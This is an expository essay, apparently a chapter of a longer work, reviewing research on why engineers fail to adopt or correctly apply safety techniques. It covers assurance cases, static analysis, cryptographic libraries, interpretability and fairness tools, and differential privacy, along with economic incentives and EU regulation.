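If ignorance were the main obstacle, people who knew about a technique would usually adopt it. Interviews with safety specialists provide a way to test this. Companies in industries such as rail, nuclear power and car manufacturing often have to prepare an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Researchers have spent almost two decades developing ways to measure how much confidence such an argument deserves. In many of these methods, an analyst assigns numbers to the pieces of evidence, and a formula combines them into a figure for the overall claim.

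For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems and had an average of 16 years' experience in the field. Thirteen knew about quantitative methods but had not used them on a real system, although some had tried them on small examples. Two had used them, three did not know about them, and one gave an unclear answer.

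Eleven of the 13 had a negative opinion of the methods, and the opinions of the other two were unclear. Some did not believe that the results meant anything, and a few thought that a baseless number was worse than none because managers might trust it. They had some grounds for doubt. Diemert and colleagues describe how two other researchers, Graydon and Holloway, tried to reproduce published examples of several methods and had little success or got implausible results.

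The methods also take a lot of work. One of them needs four numbers for each piece of evidence at the bottom of the argument and three for each claim above it. An industrial assurance case can have about 500 such elements, so an analyst would have to choose 1,500 to 2,000 numbers, and two analysts might choose quite different ones. The result might be a confidence of 0.82, and half of the interviewees saw a problem in knowing what to do with a figure like that.

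Lack of knowledge still played some part. Twelve of the 19 said the available guidance on assessing confidence, with numbers or otherwise, was inadequate. One had heard of several quantitative methods but didn't know which suited which problem. The data scientists had the same difficulty with research papers, but at an earlier stage. Here, people knew what the methods were for but not how to choose or apply one.

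The interviewees were specialists in safety-critical systems, not machine learning engineers, and the researchers found them through their own professional contacts. There were only 19 of them, so the proportions could easily differ elsewhere. But the interviews show that experienced people can know about a technique, want its intended benefits and still decide against it, perhaps correctly.

The same specialists were willing to use other new methods. Twelve had used "defeaters", deliberate attempts to state why a claim in the argument might be false. Researchers had also promoted this method, as a way to stop authors from seeing only the evidence in their favour. One participant's company first tried it after producing several safety cases for its product, and found about 25 problems it had never noticed. Colleagues and managers can examine a list of 25 problems for themselves more easily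 than a confidence of 0.82.

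## Usability: whether engineers can apply a technique correctly

Usability is how easily a tool's intended users can apply it correctly and understand its results. Poor usability can lead engineers to abandon a tool, use it wrongly, or misread its output. For example, a developer may abandon a static analysis tool because of its long list of warnings, or encrypt customers' data with a setting that makes the encryption breakable. A data scientist may miss an error shown in an accurate plot of a model's behaviour.

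In a survey of adoption, the developer who gave up would count as a non-user, while the other two could truthfully report using their tools. Those two may be worse off than people who have never heard of the tools, because they think they have dealt with the problem.

Evidence about developers giving up on a technique comes mostly from their own accounts. The evidence about misuse and misreading is stronger because these are easier to test in experiments, where researchers can set a task and check the result.

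### Why developers give up on a tool

*Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (Johnson, Song and colleagues, 2013) reports interviews with 20 developers. Sixteen worked at one large company, and four were graduate students who had worked in industry. The interviewers asked about their experience with the tools, had most of them use one while thinking aloud, and invited them to design something better.

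All 20 developers thought the tools were useful, but 19 said many of the tools did not explain warnings well enough. One developer was warned against a certain way of signalling errors but couldn't find out why it was bad or what to do instead. Seventeen had trouble adjusting the tools to their needs, and 15 said the tools did not fit the way they worked. Fourteen complained about the output, including false alarms and too many warnings. One of them remembered scrolling through a long list with no context and called it "a bunch of junk to sift through".

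Some of the developers said that false alarms would bother them less if the tools presented warnings better. No tool can eliminate both false alarms and missed errors, even in theory, as Umann and Porkoláb (2025) point out in *Why do or why don’t software developers use static analysis tools?*, a review of six surveys of developers. Clearer warnings are a more realistic goal than eliminating false alarms, and they would let a developer dismiss one in seconds.

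Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that everyone they interviewed had already used static analysis, so we can't learn from the interviews why other developers never start. The interviews also show what developers complain about, which may differ from what makes them stop using the tools.

Later surveys found similar complaints. According to Umann and Porkoláb, in 2016, 375 developers at Microsoft ranked bad warning messages as a bigger problem than false alarms. They ranked tools missing too many errors second to last among 15 possible complaints. But in a 2024 survey of people who used security tools, those who changed the settings switched checks on more often than off, which suggests they would rather put up with false alarms than miss a weakness.

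Missing a security weakness may have worse consequences than missing an ordinary error. Developers who couldn't stand the false alarms may also have already stopped using the tools, since only 204 of the 1,003 who passed the survey's screening test said they used any. These self-reports should be read with caution, because another 260 developers failed the screening test by selecting security tools that did not exist.

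Watching people work avoids some of these problems. In *Why Can't Johnny Fix Vulnerabilities* (2020), Smith, Nguyen Quang Do and Murphy-Hill examined four tools that look for security weaknesses in code: Find Security Bugs, RIPS, Flawfinder and a commercial product. Two of them spent about a day with each tool, trying to fix as many errors as they could, and noted 194 usability problems that got in their way. The researchers then watched 12 developers use two tools each, for about 20 minutes per tool. Two independent reviewers listened to the recordings and agreed on 140 occasions when a developer ran into a problem.

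About half of the 194 problems concerned information that was missing or hard to find. For example, Find Security Bugs gives a warning a severity rank such as 18 without indicating whether that is high or low. Several developers were confused by scales like this, much as the safety specialists in the previous section did not know what to do with a confidence of 0.82. Nearly all 12 developers also lacked information they needed to fix the errors. In RIPS, a summary window covered part of the results and could not be closed.

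When Find Security Bugs detects two weaknesses in the same line of code, it draws one icon exactly on top of the other, so they look like a single warning. A developer could fix a minor weakness and never learn about a serious one. None of the 12 developers mentioned this problem, perhaps because they did not notice it. Interviews are unlikely to reveal flaws that users don't notice.

Smith and colleagues did not test whether developers would keep using a tool once these problems were fixed. They also had difficulty including commercial tools, because the licences often forbid customers to publish comparisons. Only one vendor agreed to take part, on condition that the researchers did not name its product. A company choosing between commercial tools will therefore struggle to find independent evidence of how usable they are.

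### Code that works but is not secure

Developers who don't give up may still get security wrong. *You Get Where You're Looking for* (2016), as described by Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017), tested whether the source a developer consults affects the security of their code. The researchers recruited 54 people in the United States and Germany who knew how to write Android apps, most of them students. Each participant could consult only one of four sources: the official Android documentation, Stack Overflow (a website where programmers answer each other's questions), two books, or anything they liked, including the web.

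Everyone got the same four programming tasks, with 20 to 30 minutes for each. In one task, they had to make a button call a customer support number. The secure solution opens the phone's dialler with the number filled in, which needs no permission. The insecure solution requires permission to place calls directly, which gives the app more power than it needs. In another task, they had to connect to a server whose security certificate was for a different address. Accepting any certificate makes the connection work, but it also lets an attacker impersonate the server.

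The instructions did not mention security, because the researchers wanted to see whether people would think of it themselves. They had checked beforehand that every source contained a secure solution to every task.

| What participants could consult | Working solutions | Of these, secure | Of these, insecure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 17 |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 3 |
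| Two books | 37 | 27 | 10 |
| Anything | 29 | 19 | 10 |

The published percentages imply that the Stack Overflow and documentation groups each attempted 52 tasks. The Stack Overflow group solved 14 more tasks than the documentation group but did not produce a greater number of secure solutions.

Participants who were free to use any source all looked at the official documentation. But as time ran out, they often pasted in code from Stack Overflow, and their results were closer to those of the Stack Overflow group. Professional programmers completed slightly more tasks than the other participants, but their working code was no more secure.

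We should read the security figures cautiously because the researchers judged only the solutions that worked. People who finished a task with the harder documentation may have been more careful or more skilled to begin with. The time limit probably also encouraged copying, though many developers have deadlines at work.

Insecure copied code also appears in real apps. Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, examined 1.3 million Android apps and found security-related code from Stack Overflow in 15.4% of them. In 97.9% of those apps, at least one of the copied snippets was insecure.

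In a second experiment, *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), Acar, Backes and colleagues compared the tools themselves. They asked developers to encrypt data using one of five libraries (ready-made code that a program can call on) for the programming language Python. Three of the libraries, cryptography.io, Keyczar and PyNaCl, had been designed to be easy to use. The other two, PyCrypto (the most popular of the five) and M2Crypto, were not advertised as easy to use.

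The researchers emailed about 52,000 people who had contributed to Python projects on GitHub, and 256 completed the study. They assigned each person a library at random, though they later sent more people to the conditions where many were dropping out. Participants had to imagine writing an app for volunteers who collect sensitive data in dangerous places. This gave them a strong hint that security mattered, which the Android developers did not have.

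Among participants given tasks in which a single key both encrypts and decrypts, the odds that working code was secure were about 11 times higher with PyNaCl than with PyCrypto, 19 times higher with cryptography.io and 25 times higher with Keyczar. The easy libraries set most of the technical details, such as the encryption method and key length, so developers have fewer chances to choose badly.

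But removing choices did not always make a library usable. Keyczar had poor documentation, and the odds of getting a task to work with it were a tenth of those with PyCrypto. The estimate of Keyczar's security is very uncertain because it rests on only 23 working solutions, 18 of them secure. Many people assigned to Keyczar dropped out, and those who stayed may not have been typical.

The easy libraries also lacked features that developers needed. PyNaCl had no built-in way to store a key securely, so participants improvised and often made mistakes. In cryptography.io, a simple layer covered the single-key tasks, but most of the harder tasks required a lower layer called "hazmat" (hazardous materials). Participants had to make the technical choices themselves in that layer, and their code was less secure. On the hardest task, checking a server's certificate, only 22% of the attempts worked,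 and none was secure.

Example code strongly influenced what people wrote. Eleven participants using PyCrypto chose DES, an old and insecure encryption method, and nine of them mentioned blog or Stack Overflow posts that contained insecure code. When the researchers searched the web for help with encryption in PyCrypto, the top results used DES. The top results for M2Crypto used AES, a secure method, and nobody using M2Crypto chose an insecure one. M2Crypto's own documentation had no examples, so its users seem to have been lucky in what they found online.

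Participants could misuse even a good example if it came without an explanation. The documentation for cryptography.io showed how to turn a password into a key using a random value, which makes the password harder to guess. It did not explain why the value had to be random, and some participants replaced it with a fixed one.

Participants often could not tell when they had gone wrong. Acar and colleagues showed them their code afterwards and asked whether it was secure. In 78 of 396 cases, or about 20%, a participant believed that insecure code was secure. The researchers found no group that was clearly less prone to this mistake, and a background in security did not help significantly. These developers were trying to protect the data and had used an encryption library, so they would have counted as adopters in a survey.

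### Plots and metrics that engineers misread

The nearest equivalent in machine learning is a study of interpretability tools, which are meant to show how a model reaches its predictions. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company such a tool and a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

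The researchers had altered the data to imitate faults that data scientists encounter. For example, people often fill in missing ages with the average age. To imitate this, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38. The model then learned that 38-year-olds were much more likely to earn a high salary, and the plot for age had a spike at 38. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

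Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems. Two of the six were fairly easy, such as whether a model trained on data from 1994 would still work today. Participants noticed the four faults hidden in the data only 11 times out of a possible 44, even though the researchers counted any expression of doubt. Participants still rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

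Kaur and colleagues then ran a larger survey that included an experiment. They randomly assigned 197 people with machine learning experience to one of two tools. One was SHAP, which divides the credit for each prediction among the model's inputs. The other produced plots for a generalised additive model, a simpler type of model that adds up a separate effect for each input. Some participants saw the correct plots, while others saw plots with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important.

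People who saw the false plots were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for deployment as people who saw correct plots did. About two-thirds of all participants gave it a high rating for readiness. Although everyone had access to a tutorial, only 5.6% could accurately explain the scores in plots of individual predictions, and only 1.9% could do so for the other plots.

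The survey shows that people can approve a model without understanding the plots they are given, but it had no comparison group without plots, so it can't establish whether the plots led them to approve it. The participants were also judging someone else's model and faced no consequences if it failed. They might have examined their own model more carefully.

Participants with more experience of machine learning read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Those who used the additive model read their plots more accurately than those who used SHAP, found the work less demanding, and were more sceptical of the model when the plots were false. The comparison between tools was randomised, so it is good evidence that the choice of tool affects how well people understand a model.

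Engineers have similar trouble with fairness toolkits, which calculate whether a model treats groups of people differently. The difficulty starts with choosing what to measure. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 60 men and 30 women would repay. A model that approves exactly those 90 people gives loans to 60% of the men and 30% of the women, so it fails a test that compares approval rates. But it passes a test called equal opportunity, which compares approval rates only among people who would repay, because it approves all of them. An engineer has to decide which comparison matters, and the toolkit can't determine that from the data.

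According to Deng and colleagues, interviews published between 2021 and 2025 found that practitioners who wanted to use fairness toolkits often did not understand the difference between fairness metrics. *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) reported that many practitioners applied every metric in a toolkit without knowing what each one meant or whether it was appropriate, then tried to justify the model with the metrics they had picked. An engineer who runs enough tests and reports only the ones the model passes can make almost any model look fair.

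Other mistakes happen before the test. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), practitioners used a toolkit on a real machine learning task. Some tried to prevent bias against women by removing or ignoring information about each person's sex. This often fails, because a model can infer sex from other information, such as occupation. It also makes bias harder to detect, because comparing the results for men and women requires knowing each person's sex.

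Privacy techniques can also fail without any obvious sign. Differential privacy adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. A setting called epsilon (ε) controls how strong the protection is. Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718. If epsilon is 0.1, the limit is about 1.1, so an observer learns almost nothing about whether that person is in the data. If it is 10, the limit is about 22,000, and the guarantee offers very little protection.

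Differential privacy software runs equally well with an epsilon of 1 or 10, but 10 gives more accurate statistics and weaker privacy protection. An engineer who doesn't understand epsilon might choose 10 because the results look better. They could also reach 10 by accident, because privacy losses add up. Under the basic rule for adding these losses, ten statistics from the same data, each with an epsilon of 1, have a combined epsilon of 10.

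Deng and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sarathy and colleagues, who found that practitioners often lacked a basic understanding of differential privacy and so could not choose suitable methods. Engineers are therefore likely to make such mistakes, but this finding does not show how often they do.

Studies from 2023 to 2025 in Deng and colleagues' review repeatedly describe practitioners still trusting interpretability results too much or misunderstanding them, even as the tools have spread. Generative AI has made some of the work harder, because a model can produce so many different outputs that people struggle to define a fair one. Most of this evidence comes from interviews, so we know much less precisely how often engineers misuse fairness tests than how often developers misuse encryption.

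### When an easier tool leads to more mistakes

Making a technique easier to use can increase both correct use and misuse. People who would otherwise have given up will use it, and some of them will use it wrongly.

In the Android experiment, 40% of attempts using the official documentation produced working code, and 86% of that code was secure. About 35% of all attempts therefore produced secure, working code, and 6% produced insecure, working code. With Stack Overflow, 67% of attempts produced working code, but only 51% of that code was secure. The share of all attempts that produced secure, working code stayed at about 35%, while the share that produced insecure, working code rose to 33%.

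Whether this tradeoff is bad depends on what people would have done otherwise. An Android developer who can't get a feature to work may leave it out, which removes the risk that it will leak passwords. But an engineer who gives up on a safety technique will often deploy the model anyway. In that case, a clumsy fairness test may be no worse than no test, and it might reveal something useful.

Misusing a safety technique does harm when it leads people to give up other safeguards. Suppose the South Korean hospital bought an out-of-distribution detector and, trusting it, dropped its age rule, which is better at keeping children's X-rays away from the adult program. The hospital would then be less safe than it was without the detector. Similarly, a team that relies on a fairness score might skip a review that would have found a problem the score missed.

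A tool can make it easier to get code working without making the code less secure. In the Android experiment, participants with books completed almost as large a share of the tasks as those with Stack Overflow, and more of their code was secure. In the Python experiment, developers using PyNaCl or the simple layer of cryptography.io did at least as well as those using PyCrypto at writing working code for the single-key tasks, and far better at writing secure code. These libraries were easier to use because they removed choices that developers tended to get wrong. Stack Overflow also made it easier to get code working, but developers still had to judge whether the code was safe.

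Researchers could apply the same idea to some machine learning techniques. A privacy library could keep a running total of epsilon and block further queries once the total reached a limit, so engineers would not have to remember to add up the privacy losses themselves. Somebody would still have to choose a sensible limit, and the library would have to include an explanation of what the limit meant.

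Fairness testing is harder to simplify in this way. Cryptographers can agree on an encryption method that suits most programs and build it into a library, but no single fairness metric suits every loan, job application and medical test, because the right choice depends on who could be harmed and how. A toolkit that picked a metric automatically would be easy to use but often wrong. It could instead require engineers to choose a metric and write down their reasons before seeing any results. This would take more effort than running every test at once, and some engineers would probably give up, but those who continued would find it harder to pick only the tests their model passed.

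## Incentives: who pays for a safeguard and who gains

An engineer may know how to apply a safety technique correctly yet have little reason to do so. The work takes time that somebody has to pay for, and the harm it would prevent often falls on somebody else. The computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that poor incentives cause at least as much insecurity as poor technology.

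One of his examples is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security. Banking differs between countries in many ways, so the comparison can't prove that liability made the difference. But a bank that can pass its losses to customers clearly has less reason to find out how they happen.

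People also underspend on protection when their own equipment could harm strangers. For example, attackers take over many computers and use them to flood a website with traffic. Anderson suggests that someone might happily pay $100 for software to protect their own computer, but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop that computer being used to attack Amazon. The economist Hal Varian proposed making network operators pay for attacks sent from their users' machines, because the operators could press those users to install protection.

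A company that sells X-ray software is in a similar position to the British banks. If its program marks disease on a healthy infant's X-ray, the family and the hospital deal with the consequences. The company may lose a customer, but only if the hospital notices a pattern of such errors and blames the software.

### When a safeguard pays

A simple rule makes the argument more precise. Suppose that a failure has probability p in a given year and would cause a loss L. A safeguard prevents a share r of such losses and costs C a year. On average it saves p·r·L, so it is worth having if that is more than C. But a team that bears only a share s of the loss gains only that share of the saving. If the team considers nothing but its own interests, it will adopt the safeguard when

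p·r·s·L > C.

Suppose a failure has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost $5 million, and a safeguard would prevent half of such losses for $30,000 a year. The expected saving is 0.02 × 0.5 × $5 million, or $50,000 a year, which is $20,000 more than the safeguard costs. A team that bears a fifth of the loss counts only $10,000 of that saving and turns the safeguard down. The safeguard would save the team money only if the team bore more than three-fifths of the loss or, at its current share, could do the work for less than $10,000 a year.

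These figures are invented, but they illustrate how to tell a bad incentive from a good reason not to adopt a safeguard. If the same safeguard prevented only a tenth of the losses, it would save $10,000 in total, and even a team that bore the whole loss would be right to refuse it. Changing who pays for accidents would help only in the first case.

A safeguard may prevent only a small share of the failures that attackers cause. Anderson imagines a program with a million errors, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender with 10 million hours finds thousands, but probably not the one the attacker found. Anderson puts the chance that the defender has found it at 10%, though his figures imply about 1%, which strengthens his point. Defenders do better when a single fix removes many errors. A new compiler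 (the program that turns source code into a form a computer can run) might do this for a class of memory errors.

An engineer who adds a safeguard spends time on it and risks missing a deadline, while the company or its customers get most of the benefit. A safeguard can therefore be worthwhile for the company but not for the engineer, unless the company makes such work part of the job.

### Why customers don't pay for care

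Customers could reward careful suppliers by paying them more, but they often can't tell which suppliers are careful. Anderson explains the result with an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each are for sale. Only the sellers know which are which. Buyers who think the odds are even will offer $2,000, but nobody will sell a good car at that price. Only the bad cars remain, and once buyers realise this, the price falls to $1,000.

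A company that tests its X-ray software on children's images, or makes sure its confidence scores are accurate, has costs that a careless competitor avoids. If hospitals can't see the difference, the careful company can't charge for the extra work. Published comparisons would help, but suppliers' licences often forbid them, as Smith and colleagues found with security tools.

Buyers may also have poor incentives. According to Anderson, managers often choose well-known suppliers whose products they know are second-rate, because this makes them less likely to lose their jobs if something goes wrong.

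Independent evaluation is the usual remedy, and it works best when the evaluator works for the people who rely on the result. Under the Orange Book, an American standard for secure computers, the government evaluated the products it was going to use. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor paid a commercial laboratory, so it had a reason to look for the most lenient one. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and found the Common Criteria approach unsatisfactory in all of them. Disputed cases are probably worse than average, but the conflict of interest applies to the others too. The same conflict has reappeared in AI. Deng and colleagues warn that outside evaluators paid by a company to evaluate its models carry out the assessments the company has chosen, on terms it controls.

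### What changes when a client asks

A client who does care about a safeguard can ask for it. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, tested how much difference this makes. They posed as a start-up with a website for sharing sports photos, said that their developer had just left, and hired freelancers to write the code that registers new users. They randomly assigned the freelancers to job offers that either asked for secure password storage or did not mention it, and that paid either €100 or €200. (Everyone received at least €200 in the end.)

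The standard way to store a password is to hash it, converting it into a string that is hard to convert back, so that someone who steals the database can't simply read the password. Of the 21 freelancers asked for secure storage, 13 delivered it in their first version, compared with four of the 21 who were not asked.

When a freelancer's first version stored passwords as readable text, the researchers asked for a secure one. Twelve of the 18 freelancers who got this request then hashed the passwords, so most of them could have protected the passwords better from the start. Adding some form of protection typically took about three hours. One freelancer called it "a piece of cake" and finished in ten minutes, and another asked for an extra €20. Ten participants said the client should put security in the task description.

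Some freelancers wrote insecure code even when asked to make it secure. Several used Base64, a way of rewriting text that anyone can reverse, and some believed it was hard to break. The researchers' standard for "secure" was also low. Five of the 13 first versions that met it used an outdated method called MD5 in its simplest form and scored one point out of seven for quality.

Higher pay had no clear effect on security. Of the 22 participants offered €200, 11 initially delivered secure password storage, compared with six of the 20 offered €100. This difference could easily be due to chance, and Naiakshina and colleagues warn that their sample could reveal only large effects. The fee also did not depend on whether the passwords were secure, so the experiment did not test what would happen if clients paid for security itself.

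The fee did affect whether freelancers took the job. When the offer asked for security, 14 of 20 accepted it at €200, but only 11 of 31 did at €100. They seem to have regarded security as extra work that deserved extra pay, as we would expect if developers weigh the work a safeguard takes against what they get for it.

The request may have reminded people of a safeguard they had overlooked, and it may also have given them reason to think the client might reject code without it. The experiment can't separate these effects, but a client who wants a safeguard benefits from both.

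*Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) reports similar results from other groups. In the researchers' earlier laboratory studies, none of the students stored passwords securely without being asked. Many said they would have done so for a real company, so the researchers hired freelancers who thought they were working for one. Company developers later did better than either group, but their choices also varied with whether the task mentioned security.

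A client who already wants a safeguard can get more of it with very little effort by asking. But in machine learning, clients may not know what to ask for. The data scientists that Mink and colleagues interviewed doubted that their clients had heard of attacks on models, and a client who specifies only accuracy will probably get a system tuned only for accuracy.

### What an employer can do

Most developers work for an employer, who decides how much time they have and what counts as finished. *Think secure from the beginning* (Assal and Chiasson, 2019) surveyed 123 developers in Canada and the United States and found little sign of indifference to security. Participants mostly rejected statements that meant ignoring security or putting it off, and about two-thirds could give a reasonable account of what software security involves. But they often lacked support, such as a plan for dealing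 with security during development. Assal and Chiasson conclude that companies should look at how they organise the work before blaming individual developers.

Developers may have exaggerated how much they care. In the password experiment, 30 freelancers said they would store passwords securely without being told to, but 14 of them had just submitted a first version that stored them insecurely. This still strengthens the case for organisational support, because good intentions alone evidently don't produce secure code.

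In the survey, all but one of the participants who said security was unimportant to their team also thought their software was not an interesting target. Of the 43 whose software had had a security problem, 79% said it had made them more aware and concerned in the long term, and 88% said the same of their team leaders. These are recollections, but they are plausible. A team that has never had an incident may act as if p were close to zero until a bad experience changes its estimate.

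Larios-Vargas, Elazhary and colleagues (2022), in *DASP*, distinguish between being able to do something, having the opportunity and wanting to. Their framework, based on interviews with 28 practitioners, lists 33 things that could lead developers to adopt security practices. A developer who knows how to fix an error and wants to fix it still needs time and suitable tools, so another security course would help very little.

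### Low priority and unclear ownership

Evidence about machine learning employers is plentiful but one-sided. More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed report that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other development. Practitioners describe teams with too few people and too little time. Companies assign engineers to building models first, which leaves few to test those models for fairness or explain their predictions. Senior managers often resist safety work that would cost money or delay a launch.

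These studies don't show how many companies behave like this. Many participants worked in responsible AI, and people in any department may feel that their own work deserves more money. But similar complaints appear from 2019 to 2025, in different countries and occupations, and they match what practitioners say about their own careers. Some reported that colleagues avoided responsible AI work and chose projects with better resources. Others described burnout from doing work outside their formal roles.

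Small companies seem to have the greatest difficulty paying for safeguards. Crockett and colleagues (2021) found that people in small businesses and start-ups recognised the value of checking their models for bias but were struggling to stay in business. A large company can spread the cost of a specialist across dozens of products, while a start-up with one product must pay the full salary. A start-up may therefore be unable to afford a safeguard even if it would bear the whole loss from a failure.

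Companies can also neglect safeguards because nobody is responsible for them. When Mink and colleagues asked who protected the models, some participants said that nobody did. Others named the security staff, the web developers or the owner of the company, whether or not those people knew anything about machine learning. "It's not my problem, actually," one participant said. A few acted on their own initiative, including one who removed private information from a dataset. A company that depends on such people has the safeguard only while they work there.

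The way companies divide the work makes this worse. One team collects the data, another trains the model and a third runs it. An attacker who plants false examples in the training data acts at the first stage, but the damage appears at the last. Several participants did not know how other teams gathered or processed their data, and some assumed that it was safe because it came from a client or from inside the company. The people who would see the damage had no access to the data and depended on colleagues who could have checked it but had no reason to.

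Responsibility is harder still to assign when several companies build one product. A company that trains a general-purpose model may never see the data of the people who use it, and the downstream developer with that data can't see how the model works. Deng and colleagues cite Cobbe and colleagues (2023), who use the term "accountability horizon" for this limit on what each company can see. Each company can plausibly say that another was better placed to prevent a failure, and a customer may not be able to prove otherwise.

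### Pressure to launch

Managers can have sound reasons to launch early. Anderson argues that software markets often reward the first company to arrive, because a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it and because switching is expensive for customers. A company that spends six more months on security may find that a competitor already has the customers. He sums up the strategy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

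He also points out that a young platform needs outside developers to write programs for it. Strict security rules make their work harder, so the platform's owner has a reason to leave the rules out and let users deal with the consequences. A supplier of AI models that wants developers to build on them has a similar reason to avoid safeguards that make this harder.

Launch pressure affects the quality of safety work as well as the amount. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who could check for bias only superficially because they had to fit their evaluations into timetables set by product teams. A participant in Mink and colleagues' study said that projects were squeezed into such short periods that there was neither time nor energy for defences. A team under this pressure may choose a quick test that produces a number over a slower one that might reveal a reason to delay.

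Companies can include safeguard work in project schedules. In some recent studies, companies had also begun judging staff partly on how thoroughly they documented a model's performance, which gave employees a larger share of the benefit. Practitioners kept documenting even though the work was laborious. The risk is that people may write documents that satisfy the measure without helping anyone.

### When a safeguard makes the product worse

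Some safeguards make a model less accurate or less capable in ways that customers notice. How much this matters depends on the business. One of Mink and colleagues' participants thought that customers would accept lower accuracy if the project would otherwise collapse. Another, who worked on predictions for government finance, said that a bank would not accept it and that "the security guys need to adopt, not the modelers".

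The way people score models can also put safeguards at a disadvantage. For example, a benchmark that gives no credit for admitting uncertainty makes a cautious model look worse than one that guesses.

Some safeguards are meant to make a model less capable at certain tasks. Suppose an AI company removed material about cyberattacks from a model's training data to make misuse harder. Customers who use the model to test their own defences would find it less useful, while much of the benefit would go to strangers whom attackers might otherwise have harmed.

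The company might accept a loss of skill at security work if few of its customers bought the model mainly for that purpose. It would probably be much less willing to accept a similar loss at ordinary programming, even for the same gain in safety.

### Why researchers stop at the paper

University researchers who invent safety techniques build their careers largely on publications. They get most of the credit for a technique by the time a journal or conference accepts the paper. Turning the technique into dependable software, and updating it whenever other software changes, can take years and usually adds much less to a career. The engineers who would benefit work at many different companies, none of which employs the researcher.

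As a result, several of Mink and colleagues' participants had trouble finding maintained software for the methods they read about. One said that reproducing a paper's results "is never straightforward". Another complained that researchers perfected a technique without showing whether anyone could use it in practice. Deng and colleagues likewise found that researchers often evaluate their tools outside the conditions in which people would use them. This probably helps explain why Naveed and colleagues found so few evaluations of monitoring tools in live systems.

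Some researchers do work with the intended users. Wang and colleagues (2024) worked with ten practitioners to design Farsight, a tool for spotting possible harms from products built on language models. It fits into the software people use to prototype products. But somebody has to maintain a tool like this after the project ends, and research grants often don't pay for that.

### What customers and laws have changed

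If a team ignores a loss because other people bear it, those people can try to make the team care, and customers have had some success. Deng and colleagues cite two studies, by Gutierrez Lopez and Halford (2025) and Schor and colleagues (2024), in which work on explaining models' predictions gained support once companies saw that customers wanted it. One of Mink and colleagues' participants had taken data privacy courses mainly to convince large clients that the company took privacy seriously.

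A hospital could use its purchasing power in the same way. Before buying X-ray software, it could ask for the false alarm rate in each age group and for a warning when an image falls outside the approved range. Suppliers that had done the tests could then prove it, which would make differences in quality easier for buyers to see. A small hospital may have too little influence on its own, but suppliers would find it harder to ignore several hospitals asking for the same figures.

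Laws can give companies a reason to adopt safeguards that their customers don't ask for. The clearest example in Deng and colleagues' review is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Practitioners in European countries were consistently more aware of responsible AI than those elsewhere, and often said they knew about privacy and security because of the GDPR. Privacy ranked first in all four studies that compared practitioners' priorities, but the order of the rest, such as fairness and transparency, varied.

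The GDPR may not fully explain the difference between countries. The comparison combines studies with different participants and questions, and Germany also has a long tradition of works councils that represent employees. In early studies, practitioners also thought of privacy as a matter for software in general and not for their models. A law can apparently get engineers to take a subject seriously without teaching them which technique to use, as the confusion over differential privacy showed.

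The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more specific about testing. It applies its strictest rules to high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and software for screening job applicants. Suppliers must test these systems against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and must make them suitably accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, they must protect the systems against corrupted training data and inputs crafted to fool a model, attacks that many of Mink and colleagues' participants had never heard of. For a large company, the fine for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

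Under the original timetable, most of the high-risk duties would apply from August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The dates may have changed since. A deadline that might move weakens the incentive, because a company that prepares early may pay for something its competitors can put off.

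The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that train models with what it calls "systemic risk" must test them by simulating attacks and document the results. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025 and falls on frontier labs, not downstream developers.

Security law is moving in the same direction. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also adopted in 2024, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must supply products with secure default settings and no known exploitable weaknesses, test their security regularly, and fix problems throughout a support period. From September 2026, they must also report weaknesses that attackers are exploiting. Most other duties apply from December 2027, so it is too early to know whether products will become safer. The Act addresses the problem Anderson described by returning some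 of the cost of insecure software to the companies that make it. His later history of the field, *Security Economics*, reports that studies of this kind had already begun to influence EU policy.

### Whether rules produce anything but paperwork

Critics object that companies respond to such rules by producing documents rather than changing their practices. Deng and colleagues take this objection seriously and cite two precedents. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that American employers responded to anti-discrimination laws by setting up personnel offices and formal procedures, which courts came to treat as evidence of good conduct even where the treatment of employees had not changed. Ari Waldman later described a similar pattern in companies' compliance with privacy law. There are signs of this decoupling in AI too. In finance, recruitment and healthcare, which already have laws on privacy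 or discrimination, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely provided the staff or expertise to do it.

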